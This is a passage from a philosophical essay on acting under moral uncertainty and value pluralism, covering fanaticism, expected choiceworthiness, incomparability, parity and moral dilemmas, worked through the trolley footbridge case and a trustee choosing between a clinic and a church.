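Suppose she remembers an old doctrine on which people must never interfere with the course of events. On this theory, taking the pack and pushing the man are each worth −10,000, and waiting is worth 0. She is almost sure that the doctrine is false, so she gives it a credence of 0.001 and reduces her other credences in proportion. It still takes 10 points from each way of interfering:

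- Wait: 0
- Slow: (0.999 × 1.4) − (0.001 × 10,000) = −8.6
- Push: (0.999 × −1.6) − (0.001 × 10,000) = −11.6

By the same rule, she should now let all five workmen die because of a theory she is 99.9% sure is false. Any credence in it above about one in 7,000 would have this effect.

She can detect the problem by repeating the calculation without her least probable theories. If the answer changes, her choice depended on theories she barely believes. The original answer may still be right, because small risks should sometimes be decisive. For example, Barbara, the police officer at the shooting range, should not fire if there is a 0.1% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets.

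### What makes a rule fanatical

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an exact definition of fanaticism. Take any guaranteed amount of choiceworthiness *d* and any probability *p*, however small. A rule is fanatical if two things are true:

- There is a finite amount so good that a probability *p* of getting it, with a morally neutral result otherwise, is better than *d* for certain.
- There is a finite amount so bad that *d* for certain is better than a probability *p* of getting it, with a morally neutral result otherwise.

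Maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical if choiceworthiness has no upper or lower limit. For instance, when *d* is positive, any amount greater than *d*/*p* is enough.

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case called Lives or Souls. You are extremely confident that you should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, where your donation will save a child's life. You also have evidence that the Against Hell Foundation reliably converts people to a religion that promises to save them from eternal damnation. You have almost no faith in this religion, but you accept that if it is true, saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. If your credence in it is one in a million and a soul is worth more than a million lives, you should let the child die and pay for a conversion.

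The probability doesn't have to be so small. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right room. Four people live in the left room, but there is a 50% chance that they are out. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian theory that favours the left room, where it would save two people on average. It has 0.01 credence in a deontological theory that favours saving the person it knows is in danger.

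| Option | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right. Its credences represent how much support each theory has in society, so Szabo and colleagues object that it ignores a theory that nearly everyone it serves accepts. The objection is weaker against a person whose credences are her own estimates of how likely each theory is to be true, because she isn't failing to represent a group of people when she overrules a theory.

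Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be on their scale, and they propose two replacements. One is to choose the option with the highest median value. To find an option's median, the agent orders its possible values from lowest to highest and adds up her credences in that order until she reaches half of the total. The value at that point is the median. They prove that this rule isn't fanatical at all. But in the footbridge case, utilitarianism has more than half of her credence, so the medians are the utilitarian values of 0, 3 and 4, and under this rule she should push the man. The rule ignores the doctrine of non-interference, but it also ignores a deontological theory with a credence of about 0.4.

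Their other replacement is a trimmed average, which leaves out the most extreme values. If the agent trims 1% of her credence from each end, the doctrine is left out and she takes the pack. However, the result changes suddenly around the cut-off. If her credence in the doctrine is exactly 1%, it has no influence, but if it is 1.02%, enough remains after trimming to make her wait.

### Borrowing a cure from decision theory

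Fanaticism is also a problem for people who have no moral doubts. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises someone an astronomical reward for handing over her wallet. She can't be certain that he is lying, so if he promises enough, handing it over has a higher expected value than keeping it. MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever solves this problem for ordinary uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts this because several of the available solutions work worse for moral uncertainty.

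The simplest solution is to ignore very small probabilities. The agent on the footbridge could ignore any theory with a credence below 0.002, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to such policies. Any threshold seems arbitrary. The result also depends on how she divides the possibilities. If she counted utilitarianism as 600 slightly different theories, each would fall below 0.002 and she would have to ignore them all. And if two options were equally good on the remaining theories, she would have no reason to avoid one that was monstrous on a theory she had ignored.

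Small risks can also add up. A driver who ignores a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of killing a pedestrian has about a 31% chance of killing someone within a year. This objection is weaker for moral doubt. If the agent ignores the doctrine of non-interference every day for a year, the probability that it is true stays at 0.001, but if it is true, she will have done hundreds of grave wrongs.

Another solution is to limit how much value can count. Total utilitarianism has no such limit, so we can't say that every moral theory has one. Baker finds the lack of a limit plausible, and quotes Bradley Monton's remark that one can always imagine more "sweet little orphans" whose well-being matters just as much. An agent with any credence in such a theory is still exposed to fanaticism.

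She could instead put the limit in her own attitude to risk, by converting choiceworthiness into a utility that levels off. Baker uses the function *U*(*x*) = 100 × tanh(*x*/100), which hardly changes small numbers and stays between −100 and 100. In his example, an agent has 0.99999 credence in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one.

| Option | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected utility |
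|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| Second | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 5 |

Maximising expected utility selects the first option, as most people would want. On the footbridge, the doctrine of non-interference would now reduce the expected utility of each way of interfering by only 0.1. Slow would have an expected utility of about 1.3, and the agent could take the pack.

The drawback is that large stakes become hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.49 in one theory and 0.51 in its rival. One option is worth 100,000 on the first theory and nothing on the second. Another is worth 10,000 on the second theory and nothing on the first. Baker thinks the agent should choose the first option, since ten times as much is at stake and the credences are nearly equal. But both numbers convert to almost exactly 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49. A different function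 would correct this case, but the same problem would arise with larger numbers.

Being cautious about risk is not enough either. In Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of a better result, for example by squaring its probability. A 50% chance of 10 is then worth 2.5 instead of 5. But the square of a tiny probability is still above zero, so a large enough prize outweighs it. Caution also increases the effect of the extreme theory when it implies a possible loss. With squaring, the doctrine lowers Slow by about 20 points instead of 10.

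Baker also considers "knowledge-first" decision theory, which allows people to ignore anything they know to be false, even if they aren't certain that it is false. The victim plausibly knows that the mugger has no godlike powers, but it is harder to claim to know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, a twentieth-century philosopher, believed in absolute prohibitions, and Baker thinks it overconfident to claim to know that they were wrong. He also gives the example of longtermism, according to which many present choices have enormous stakes because they affect countless people in the future.

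The hardest theories to exclude are what Baker calls amplifications. One example is the deontology with an exchange rate of 1,000, which differs from the ordinary version only in treating everything as mattering more. If there is a universal scale on which the two versions differ, it is hard to see how the agent could know that the amplified one is false.

### Normalising or bargaining instead

Normalisation rescales an extreme theory's numbers so that the theory can't dominate the decision. If every theory has the same range in the footbridge case, the doctrine of non-interference gets only 0.1% of the weight, and the pack wins easily.

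Baker objects that normalisation prevents fanaticism only by making the rule insensitive to stakes. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of charity and in Dudeism, a jokey religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that mainly teaches people to take it easy. It seems that she should spend far more of her time and money on charity than on bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. But after normalisation, the rule gives the two views equal influence on her choice.

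This is a fair objection to normalising over the options available in a single choice, which MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer. It is less convincing against normalising over all possible options, because a theory can then still treat one choice as more important than most. MacAskill and colleagues could also reply that they normalise only when theories have no other basis for comparison, whereas Baker's example assumes we can already see that Singer's view has more at stake. But they would then have no remedy for fanaticism when theories can be compared, which is when enormous stakes are most meaningful.

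Bargaining resists fanaticism because multiplying all of a theory's numbers by the same amount doesn't change the agreement. In Lives or Souls, a donor with $5,000 and a one-in-a-million credence in the religion would give its representative half a cent to spend.

But a theory with very little credence can still block an agreement if every theory's representative has to consent, as under Nash's formula. Suppose the disagreement point is the lottery weighted by credence. On the doctrine of non-interference, this lottery has an expected value of about −5,994, because there is a 40.06% chance that the agent will wait. Taking the pack is worth −10,000 on the doctrine, so its representative will veto the deal, even though the pack is better than the lottery on both utilitarianism and deontology. The agent is then left with the lottery, and with about a 60% chance of pushing the man. A moral parliament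 avoids this, because the utilitarian and deontological delegates have 99.9% of the votes and can make a deal without the other representative.

### Why some fanaticism is hard to avoid

Some philosophers think fanaticism is correct, or at least less bad than the alternatives. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* compares giving $2,000 to a malaria charity with giving it to speculative research into positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research donation has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist on computers made of positronium. In the version in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the researchers admit that the project is probably physically impossible, but a fanatic would still fund it. Wilkinson argues that anyone who refuses has to accept other implausible conclusions, for example that what they should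 do can depend on distant events that their choice does not affect.

A simpler argument from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy should worry a benevolent agent in particular. Suppose she can either give an extra year of life to one of a thousand strangers, chosen at random, or take a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving all of them an extra year and a day. Each stranger has the same chance of benefiting either way, but would benefit slightly more from the second plan, so all thousand would want her to choose it. Yet the second plan has a 99.9% chance of helping nobody, while the first is certain to help someone. The same reasoning applies to any larger number of people.

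The argument relies on three premises: that a prospect is better overall if it is better for each person, that choosing a beneficiary at random doesn't change the value of the benefit, and that "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). These premises are hard for a benevolent agent to reject, but they don't establish full fanaticism. Someone who maximised expected average welfare could accept all three, provided there was a limit to how well off each person could be.

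Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that our objections to fanaticism are more than first impressions, because they grow stronger as we think about the subject. He raises a problem about the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, saving two lives if this happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected lives saved should therefore prefer the gamble to every one of its possible results. Even if it had just saved a billion people, she would want to exchange that result for another try. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fanatics who accept such gambles will sometimes pay to avoid information or make a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than an available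 alternative.

The agent on the bridge can't settle this debate before the trolley arrives, but she can ask where the 0.001 came from. If it only means that she can't rule the doctrine out, she could as easily have written 0.0001, and then she would take the pack. She should also look for an opposite theory that is about as credible. Suppose she gives another 0.001 to a theory on which doing nothing while people die is worth −10,000. All three options now lose about 10 points, and Slow is best again. If she lowered her credence in the second theory to 0.0008, she would have to wait. She has little reason to abandon five people when the choice depends on such small differences between credences she can't measure. The donor in Lives or Souls has a similar problem, since another religion might damn the converts.

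### Doubt about the rule itself

She may also be unsure which rule to use. Suppose she has 0.7 credence that she should maximise expected choiceworthiness and 0.3 that she should follow her favourite theory. The first rule selects Slow and the second selects Push. To act while unsure between them, she needs a second-level rule for combining the two. But she may doubt that rule too and need a third-level rule, and so on without end.

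According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Weatherson thinks this regress is fatal to the search for rational rules for moral uncertainty. Excluders can also use the regress to support their view. If the agent must stop somewhere and follow the right rule, whatever her doubts about it, they can ask why she shouldn't stop sooner and follow the right moral theory.

Andrew Sepielli replied in 2014 that even if the agent can never take all her doubts into account, it may be more rational to take more of them into account. A nurse who checks a dose twice can't check her method of checking, but the patient is still safer. This is a good reason not to give up just because the task can't be finished. The reply is less effective against Excluders, who deny that any rule for moral doubt is sound, because the second check makes the patient safer only if the nurse's method is sound.

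Philip Trammell showed in 2021 that, under some conditions, the rules an agent takes seriously converge on one ranking of the options as she moves up the levels of the regress. She can then be certain which option is best while still unsure which rule is right.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Farah has equal credence in two moral theories. A bold option is worth 12 on one and 0 on the other, while a safe option is worth 4.5 on both. She also has equal credence in two rules. One takes a plain average, and the other, more cautious rule gives two-thirds of the weight to the lower number. The bold option scores 6 on the first rule and 4 on the second, so the rules disagree about whether it is better than the safe one. When Farah applies both rules to these two scores, she gets 5 from the average and about 4.67 from the cautious rule. Both are above 4.5, so both rules now favour the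 bold option. If she kept repeating this step, both scores would approach 4.8.

Farah's rules converge because they use the same scale and always give a score between the two numbers they combine. Many real rules don't work like this. My Favourite Theory, for example, only identifies which options are permissible, so it gives no score to average with the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the assumptions behind Trammell's result "moderately strong". How far the result weakens Weatherson's objection depends on whether agents often meet these assumptions, or whether rationality requires them to.

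Doubt about rules can also bring fanaticism back. Baker points out that someone who limits her utility to avoid fanaticism should be uncertain whether such caution is right. Suppose she has 99% credence in maximising limited utility and 1% in maximising expected choiceworthiness. Suppose also that the fanatical theory in Baker's example now values the second option at a billion. That option has an expected utility of about 5 but an expected choiceworthiness of about 10,005. If she averages each option's two scores, weighted by her credence in each rule, the second option gets about 105 and the first about 10. Limiting her utility no longer prevents fanaticism, because the second option scores so highly under a rule she thinks is probably wrong.

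Baker draws no practical conclusion from cases like this, because there is no agreed method for combining the rules. But he thinks anyone who relies on limited utility has to explain why she may ignore the rival rule. One explanation would be that moral doubt should affect choices but doubt about decision theory shouldn't, so an agent should follow the correct decision theory whether or not she believes it. This would stop the regress, but its defenders would need a reason to treat the two kinds of doubt differently.

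Baker notes that My Favourite Theory, the moral parliament and the Excluders' view all avoid fanaticism, and he counts this in their favour, but he doesn't claim to have refuted the rule. My Favourite Theory avoids fanaticism only by ignoring stakes.

### Whether to wait

MacAskill and colleagues point out that people have to act now, although nobody is going to resolve the hardest moral questions soon. But an agent can sometimes put off a particular decision to think, read or talk to people who disagree with her. Whether she should depends on how likely she is to change her mind and how bad the delay would be.

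Suppose Ines manages a trust that owns a marsh, and she can have the marsh drained to build homes. She has 0.7 credence that only people's welfare matters and 0.3 that wild places also matter for their own sake.

| Option | Only people matter (0.7) | Wild places matter too (0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the marsh now | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Leave it as it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |

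If these were her only options, Ines should drain the marsh. But she could also spend a year studying the question before deciding. The delay would subtract 1 point under either theory, because families would wait longer for homes. If she were sure to learn which theory is true, she would drain the marsh when only people matter and leave it otherwise. Waiting would then be worth (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) − 1 = 6.

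A year of reading is unlikely to produce certainty. Suppose instead that it has a two-thirds chance of raising her credence in the first theory to 0.9 and a one-third chance of lowering it to 0.3. These average 0.7, as they should, because if she expected to become more confident, she would already have reason to be. At 0.9, draining the marsh is worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) = 7. At 0.3, it is worth −11, so she would leave it alone. The value of waiting is therefore (⅔ × 7) + (⅓ × 0) − 1, or about 3.7. This is well above the 1 point she would get from draining the marsh now, even though draining was the best choice on her current credences.

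Waiting is valuable here because what she learns could change her decision. If the reading would move her credence only to 0.72 or 0.68, she would drain the marsh either way, and the delay would be a waste. Waiting also matters because she can still drain the marsh next year but can't restore it once it is drained. If draining were easy to reverse, she could build the homes now and keep reading.

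Moral information doesn't help under every rule, as Ruth's plan to read two books and then follow her favourite theory showed. If Ines accepted fanaticism, she would spend little time on marshes. Baker thinks a fanatic's most important research would be into the theories on which the stakes are highest, and that this would lead her from philosophy to comparative religion and mysticism.

On the footbridge, with only the original two theories, knowing which was true would raise the expected value of the choice from 1.4 to (0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 0) = 2.4. But the agent has no way to get this information. If she stops to think, the trolley will reach the five workmen, so postponing the decision is the same as choosing Wait.

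Many other choices allow more time. A donor torn between causes can set her money aside for a year, although people she could have helped may die in the meantime. The government considering a carbon tax can also delay, but emissions will continue while it deliberates, and they will harm people in the future. It might do better to introduce a modest tax now and raise or repeal it as its view becomes clearer.

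## When several values give no single ranking

Suppose the agent on the footbridge now knows which moral theory is true, and that theory contains two basic values, the lives she can save and the man's right to be left alone. She also knows every relevant fact about the trolley and wishes all six people well. She may still be unable to select one option as best, because there may be no exact rate for trading lives against the man's right.

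When she compared two rival theories, she could average over the possible exchange rates, but that made sense only if one of those rates was correct. If the true theory contains no exact rate, she has nothing to estimate. Benevolence doesn't help either, since it moves her to care about both the five and the man. Her choice is then underdetermined, meaning the facts and her good will are compatible with more than one option.

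### Basic values and everyday goods

Almost everyone agrees that many different things are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes this modest claim from foundational pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that don't reduce to each other or to a single "supervalue". Monists think there is only one basic value. A hedonist, for example, thinks only pleasure is good for its own sake, but she can still value friendship, knowledge and hot baths for the pleasure they bring. If she has to choose between a bath and a book, she can ask which would give more pleasure. A foundational pluralist who thinks beauty and welfare are both basic values has no further value by which to compare them when she has to choose between them.

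Pluralism is also compatible with objective moral truth, so it differs from relativism. A pluralist can think that liberty and equality matter everywhere, whatever anyone believes, and that they still conflict.

W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), was a pluralist about duties: he thought we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing harm we have caused and helping others, and that no single principle underlies them all. He called them prima facie duties because each one settles what we must do only if no stronger duty conflicts with it. If you have promised to meet a friend and pass a car crash on the way, you should normally break the promise and help. Ross had no formula for the strength of a duty and relied on judgement in each case.

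Ross was also a pluralist about goods. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, gives Ross's list as virtue, deserved and innocent pleasure, knowledge, and the distribution of pleasure and pain according to virtue and vice. He left out the enjoyment of beauty because he considered it a blend of pleasure and insight, both of which he had already counted.

Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas, was more pessimistic about conflicts between values. He thought liberty and equality conflict at the most fundamental level, and that people may sometimes face a choice between such values that reason can't settle. He was mainly defending liberal politics, but his view has also influenced moral philosophers. On Ross's view, the person at the car crash may need good judgement to see which duty is stronger, but if Berlin is right, even good judgement may not settle the choice.

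### Whether a trade-off needs a common measure

Monists can reply that people make reasoned choices between supposedly separate values. For example, a trustee who can spend a legacy on a clinic or a medieval church would choose the clinic if it treated a thousand patients a year, and the church if the clinic treated only ten. A monist will conclude that she is measuring health and beauty on one scale, since otherwise she would have no reason to change her mind as the number of patients falls.

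Bernard Williams thought the assumption behind this reply was powerful but had no basis. He argued that we can weigh an aesthetic consideration against an economic one without treating both as examples of some third thing. James Griffin proposed that an informed person can rank very different goods by what each is worth to her life, even if they have no ingredient in common. But "worth to one's life" seems to be the supervalue under another name. Heathwood raises a similar worry about the more radical view that each good is good in its own way. If love and achievement both make a life better, they seem to have a common measure.

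The trustee's difficulty doesn't depend on the pluralist winning this argument. Her two choices show that restoring the church is worth more than treating ten patients and less than treating a thousand, but not that there is an exact number in between at which the two are worth the same. If there is one, she can rank every plan despite having two basic values. If there isn't, some pairs of plans will have no ranking. Monists can have the same problem. Franz Brentano, whom Heathwood quotes, thought it foolish to claim that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied 127 or 1,077 times, would equal the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. Whether the trustee's decision is underdetermined therefore depends less on how many basic values there are than on how exactly they trade off.

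### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers mainly rely on one argument to show that two options can lack a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's case of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. For the trustee, it goes like this:

1. The clinic is neither better nor worse than the church.
2. A clinic that opens for one extra hour a week is better than the original clinic.
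3. The clinic with the extra hour is still not better than the church.
4. If the original clinic and the church were equally good, anything better than the clinic would also be better than the church.
5. By steps 2 and 3, the improved clinic is better than the original clinic but not better than the church. So the clinic and the church aren't equally good.
6. The clinic is therefore not better than the church, not worse and not equally good.

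Step 4 is hard to reject. If two sacks weigh exactly the same, adding a grain to one makes it heavier than the other. Unlike the sacks, neither of the trustee's plans becomes better than the other when it gains an extra hour.

On Raz's account, the clinic and the church are incomparable. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) defines two options as incomparable when it is false that the first is better than the second, false that it is worse, and false that the two are equally good. On this view the argument is sound, and the extra hour changes nothing because the clinic and the church were never equally good.

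Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that all three usual relations (better, worse and equal) fail, but argues for a fourth, "on a par". Options on a par are comparable without being equal. Her main example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that, between such different artists, one small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics suspect that this reasoning resembles the paradox in which removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap.

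The third account is based on vagueness. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks "better" is like this. He treats a vague word as having many precise versions, or "sharpenings", and counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true on all of them. The clinic is better than the church on some sharpenings of "better" and worse on others, so neither step 1 nor step 3 is definitely true. Gustafsson (2013) rejects the argument because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate.

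Broome once supported the vagueness view with a "collapsing principle". The principle is that if Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France is not definitely not better than Ireland, then France is definitely better. Luke Elson produced a counterexample. He prefers large countries for his holidays and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so the principle implies that France is definitely the better destination. But France could be definitely better only if it were definitely large. Broome accepts the counterexample, though he still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends the vagueness view without the principle.

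Broome now relies more on the point that hard choices come in degrees. As the plan for the church improves, it gets closer to being better than the clinic. If the difficulty is vagueness, this is easy to explain, because the church is better on more and more sharpenings. But if the two are definitely unranked, every version of the church within the gap has the same standing against the clinic, and that standing changes abruptly at the edge of the gap.

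Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that we can settle a vague question by simply deciding on an answer, but we can't settle a hard choice that way. Once we decide to call a borderline man bald, no question remains, but if the trustee declares the clinic better, she has not settled whether it is. This fits most people's experience of hard choices. Someone who thinks hard choices are vague cases could answer that the question feels open only because so much depends on it. Chang denies that the openness is a feeling, and she also finds it in low-stakes cases, such as a teacher judging two children's finger paintings.

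Some philosophers reject all three accounts and think there is always an exact ranking, which we sometimes cannot discover. If they are right, the trustee simply does not know the ranking and can use the methods for uncertainty. But she would have to believe that, at some exact point, one more minute of opening time makes the clinic better than the church.

### How far the weights range

The agent on the footbridge can work out how much of the ranking her two values leave undecided. Let the value of an option be the net number of lives it saves plus *m* times its number in the deontological column, which now measures only how badly the option violates the man's right. Taking his pack then counts as much as losing *m* lives, and killing him counts as much as losing 10*m*.

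- Wait: 0
- Slow: 3 − *m*
- Push: 4 − 10*m*

Push beats Slow when 4 − 10*m* is greater than 3 − *m*, that is, when *m* is below 1/9. Slow beats Wait when *m* is below 3. So Push is best when *m* is below 1/9, Slow is best between 1/9 and 3, and Wait is best above 3.

| Weight *m* | Wait | Slow | Push | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 2.95 | 3.5 | Push |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −1 | Slow |
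| 2 | 0 | 1 | −16 | Slow |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | −46 | Wait |

If every weight from 0.05 to 5 is reasonable, each option is best on some reasonable weight, so all three are permissible. If only weights from 0.5 to 2 are reasonable, Slow is best on all of them and is the only permissible option, even though there is still no exact rate. Having several values therefore leaves a choice open only to the extent that reasonable weights favor different options. Someone who defends pushing the man has to show that a weight below 1/9 is reasonable, not just that values conflict.

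She can test a weight by checking what else it implies. If she can only push or wait, pushing is better when it saves a net of more than 10*m* lives. With a weight of 0.05, she should kill one person to save two. With a weight of 5, she should refuse unless it would save a net of more than 50. A weight of 0.3 implies that she should push the man when there is no other way to save the five, but take his pack when she can. So people who disagree about the original footbridge case may agree about the version with the pack.

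The three accounts interpret the range differently. On the incomparability view, one option is better than another only if it is better on every reasonable weight. On Broome's view, each weight is a sharpening, so with the wide range, pushing the man is neither definitely permissible nor definitely impermissible. Wlodek Rabinowicz's account is probably the closest match. He thinks that one option is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and that two are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. Each reasonable weight then corresponds to a permissible set of preferences.

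The calculation does not model Chang's view, because she argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that we can't represent parity by giving options intervals of value. She also thinks that the number of lives saved, taken alone, leaves no room for parity, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another. Any parity in the footbridge case must therefore come from the man's right.

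The agent may not know whether the wide range or the narrow one is correct. This would be real moral uncertainty, but the choice here is easy because Slow is permissible on both ranges, whereas Push and Wait are permissible only on the wide one. She can take the pack without comparing stakes, just as Jane could order the risotto.

### Choosing inside the gap

Suppose the wide range is correct and she has to choose among three permissible options. If a choice is justified only when the option is at least as good as every alternative, none of the three is justified. Amartya Sen's test requires only that no alternative be better, and all three pass.

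Raz thinks she may then simply pick. In his view, reasons often only make several options eligible, and the will selects one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this sounds right for choosing between a banana and a pear but not for a moral choice. If the agent pushes the man, his family could fairly ask why he had to die, and "nothing ruled out pushing him" would be a poor answer.

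Chang thinks the agent can do more than pick without a reason. She can commit herself to one of the values, which can create a new reason to choose the option that serves it. She could also draw lots. Chang's principles permit tossing a coin between equally good options, but options in the gap are not equal, so the agent would need another reason to use a lottery, such as avoiding favouritism towards patients or churchgoers. Or she could look for an option that is good enough on every value. In the footbridge case this favours Slow, because Wait saves nobody and Push kills the man.

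A series of choices shows what can go wrong. Suppose the trustee has three possible plans.

| Plan | Welfare | Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Build the clinic | 10 | 2 |
| Restore the church fully | 3 | 9 |
| Restore the church cheaply | 2 | 8 |

A point of beauty may reasonably count for anything from half a point of welfare to two points. In spring, she chooses the clinic over the full restoration. By autumn, the skilled masons have left and only the cheap restoration is available, so she switches to that. Each choice is best on some reasonable weight, but she ends up with 2 in welfare and 8 in beauty, when the full restoration would have given her 3 and 9.

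If she made a mistake, it is that no single weight on beauty supports both choices. The clinic is at least as good as the full restoration only if a point of beauty is worth at most 1 point of welfare, but the cheap restoration is at least as good as the clinic only if a point of beauty is worth at least 4/3 points of welfare.

Broome discusses a similar series of choices using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France, who must choose between looking after his mother and escaping to join the Free French Forces. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain, then takes a more dangerous one the next day. If the options are definitely unranked, each choice is permissible and it is hard to say where he went wrong. If "better" is vague, then however we make the word precise, one of the two choices is wrong, so he has definitely made a mistake, although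 neither choice is definitely the mistaken one.

Chang thinks it is not a mistake. She calls such losses "normative leakage" and argues that people facing hard cases are free to change direction, even at a loss. This is plausible when someone gives up investment banking for interior design and then returns to a bank that no longer pays a bonus. It is much less plausible for the trustee, because the town bears the loss when she changes direction. A benevolent agent has reason to avoid such losses whether or not incurring them is irrational.

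If she picks freely each time, she could give up the full restoration for the clinic, then give up the clinic for a worse restoration. Broome once suggested that in choosing the clinic over the full restoration, she also chooses it over any worse one, so she should keep to that decision unless she is ready to disown her first choice. This prevents the loss only if she doesn't change her mind.

Tossing a fair coin at each choice gives a 25% chance of ending with the cheap restoration, which happens if the clinic wins the first toss and loses the second. It can't happen if she uses a single draw to fix a weight for both choices. Caspar Hare found another puzzle about lotteries. Suppose one lottery gives the town the clinic on heads and the church on tails. A second gives the church on heads and the clinic on tails, plus £100 either way. However the coin lands, the second lottery's result isn't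 better than the first's, because an extra £100 doesn't make either building better than the other. Yet the second lottery seems obviously preferable, and it has a higher expected value on every reasonable weight. Hare would choose the second, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is little consensus.

Accepting any plan that is good enough protects the trustee only if she sets the right minimum. If she requires at least 3 points on each value, only the full restoration qualifies, so she keeps it. If she requires 2, all three plans qualify and she can still make the bad switch. Some philosophers admire people who settle for enough, but a trustee settles on behalf of other people. She should use a minimum to choose among permissible plans, not to excuse taking a worse one.

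The best protection is to commit to a weight and apply it to related choices. If she counts a point of beauty as 0.8 points of welfare, she will choose the clinic in spring and keep it in autumn. With any fixed positive weight, she will never swap a plan for one that is worse on both values. Keeping her choices consistent and letting the town plan around them is enough to justify the commitment, so she doesn't have to agree with Chang that it creates a new reason. Committing doesn't settle which weight to choose, but looking for an option that is good enough on every value can help. For the footbridge, this approach favors Slow, which a weight of 1 supports.

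### When every option is wrong

In these cases the agent has several permissible options, whereas in a genuine moral dilemma she has none. Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, defines a dilemma as a situation in which someone has absolute obligations to do two things but can't do both. By "absolute", he means not just prima facie. Ross's theory therefore doesn't predict any dilemmas, because the weaker of two conflicting duties isn't an absolute obligation.

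A dilemma can arise even when the values involved are comparable. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. The two deaths may be exactly equally bad. If she wrongs whichever child she gives up, it is because her obligations to them are equally strong.

Killoren suggests that trolley cases may be dilemmas too. He imagines that 20 people are on the track and considers four claims:

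- The bystander must throw the switch.
- The person on the bridge must not push the man.
- Both of these are true only if there is a morally relevant difference between the cases.
- There is no such difference.

These can't all be true. Most philosophers reject one of the first two or keep looking for a difference. Killoren proposes rejecting the third. He suggests that in both cases the agent has an obligation to kill one person to save 20 and an obligation not to. His evidence that there is no relevant difference is that philosophers have proposed many over four decades and none has won majority support. He presents this as only some evidence, and it is fairly weak, since few answers to trolley questions have won majority support. His solution also implies that people on the footbridge have an obligation to push, which many of those who share his second intuition will find incredible.

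Even if he is right, the agent has to choose. Suppose she has an absolute obligation to save as many lives as she can and another not to lay hands on the man. Waiting violates the first and pushing violates the second. Taking the pack violates both, because she robs the man and lets two workmen die when she could have saved them. If she only counted violations, she would have to reject taking the pack, which seems absurd when it saves three people without killing anyone. She therefore has to consider how serious each violation is, which means weighing her two values again.

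The agent will probably regret whatever she does. Williams and Michael Stocker thought such regret could be rational even after the right choice, and that it supports pluralism. If the better option only contained more of the same value, they argued, there would be nothing in the other to miss. Thomas Hurka replied on behalf of monists with a choice between giving five units of pleasure to one person and ten to another. You should give the ten, but you can still regret that the first person got nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, for the monist, this is not a moral loss, since only the amount of pleasure matters morally. Still, Hurka's example shows that regret is possible even when the options can be ranked. Griffin made a similar point about irreplaceable things. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate, even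 if she clearly prefers vanilla.

The agent can't infer from her regret that she did wrong. If she takes the pack, she can reasonably mourn the two workmen and feel that she owes the man an apology, a new pack and a visit to a doctor, even if taking the pack was clearly the best thing to do. Guilt is different because it implies that she did wrong. It would be appropriate only if she had faced a genuine dilemma, and then she would have had reason to feel guilty whichever option she chose.

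## When moral truth is relative to a standard

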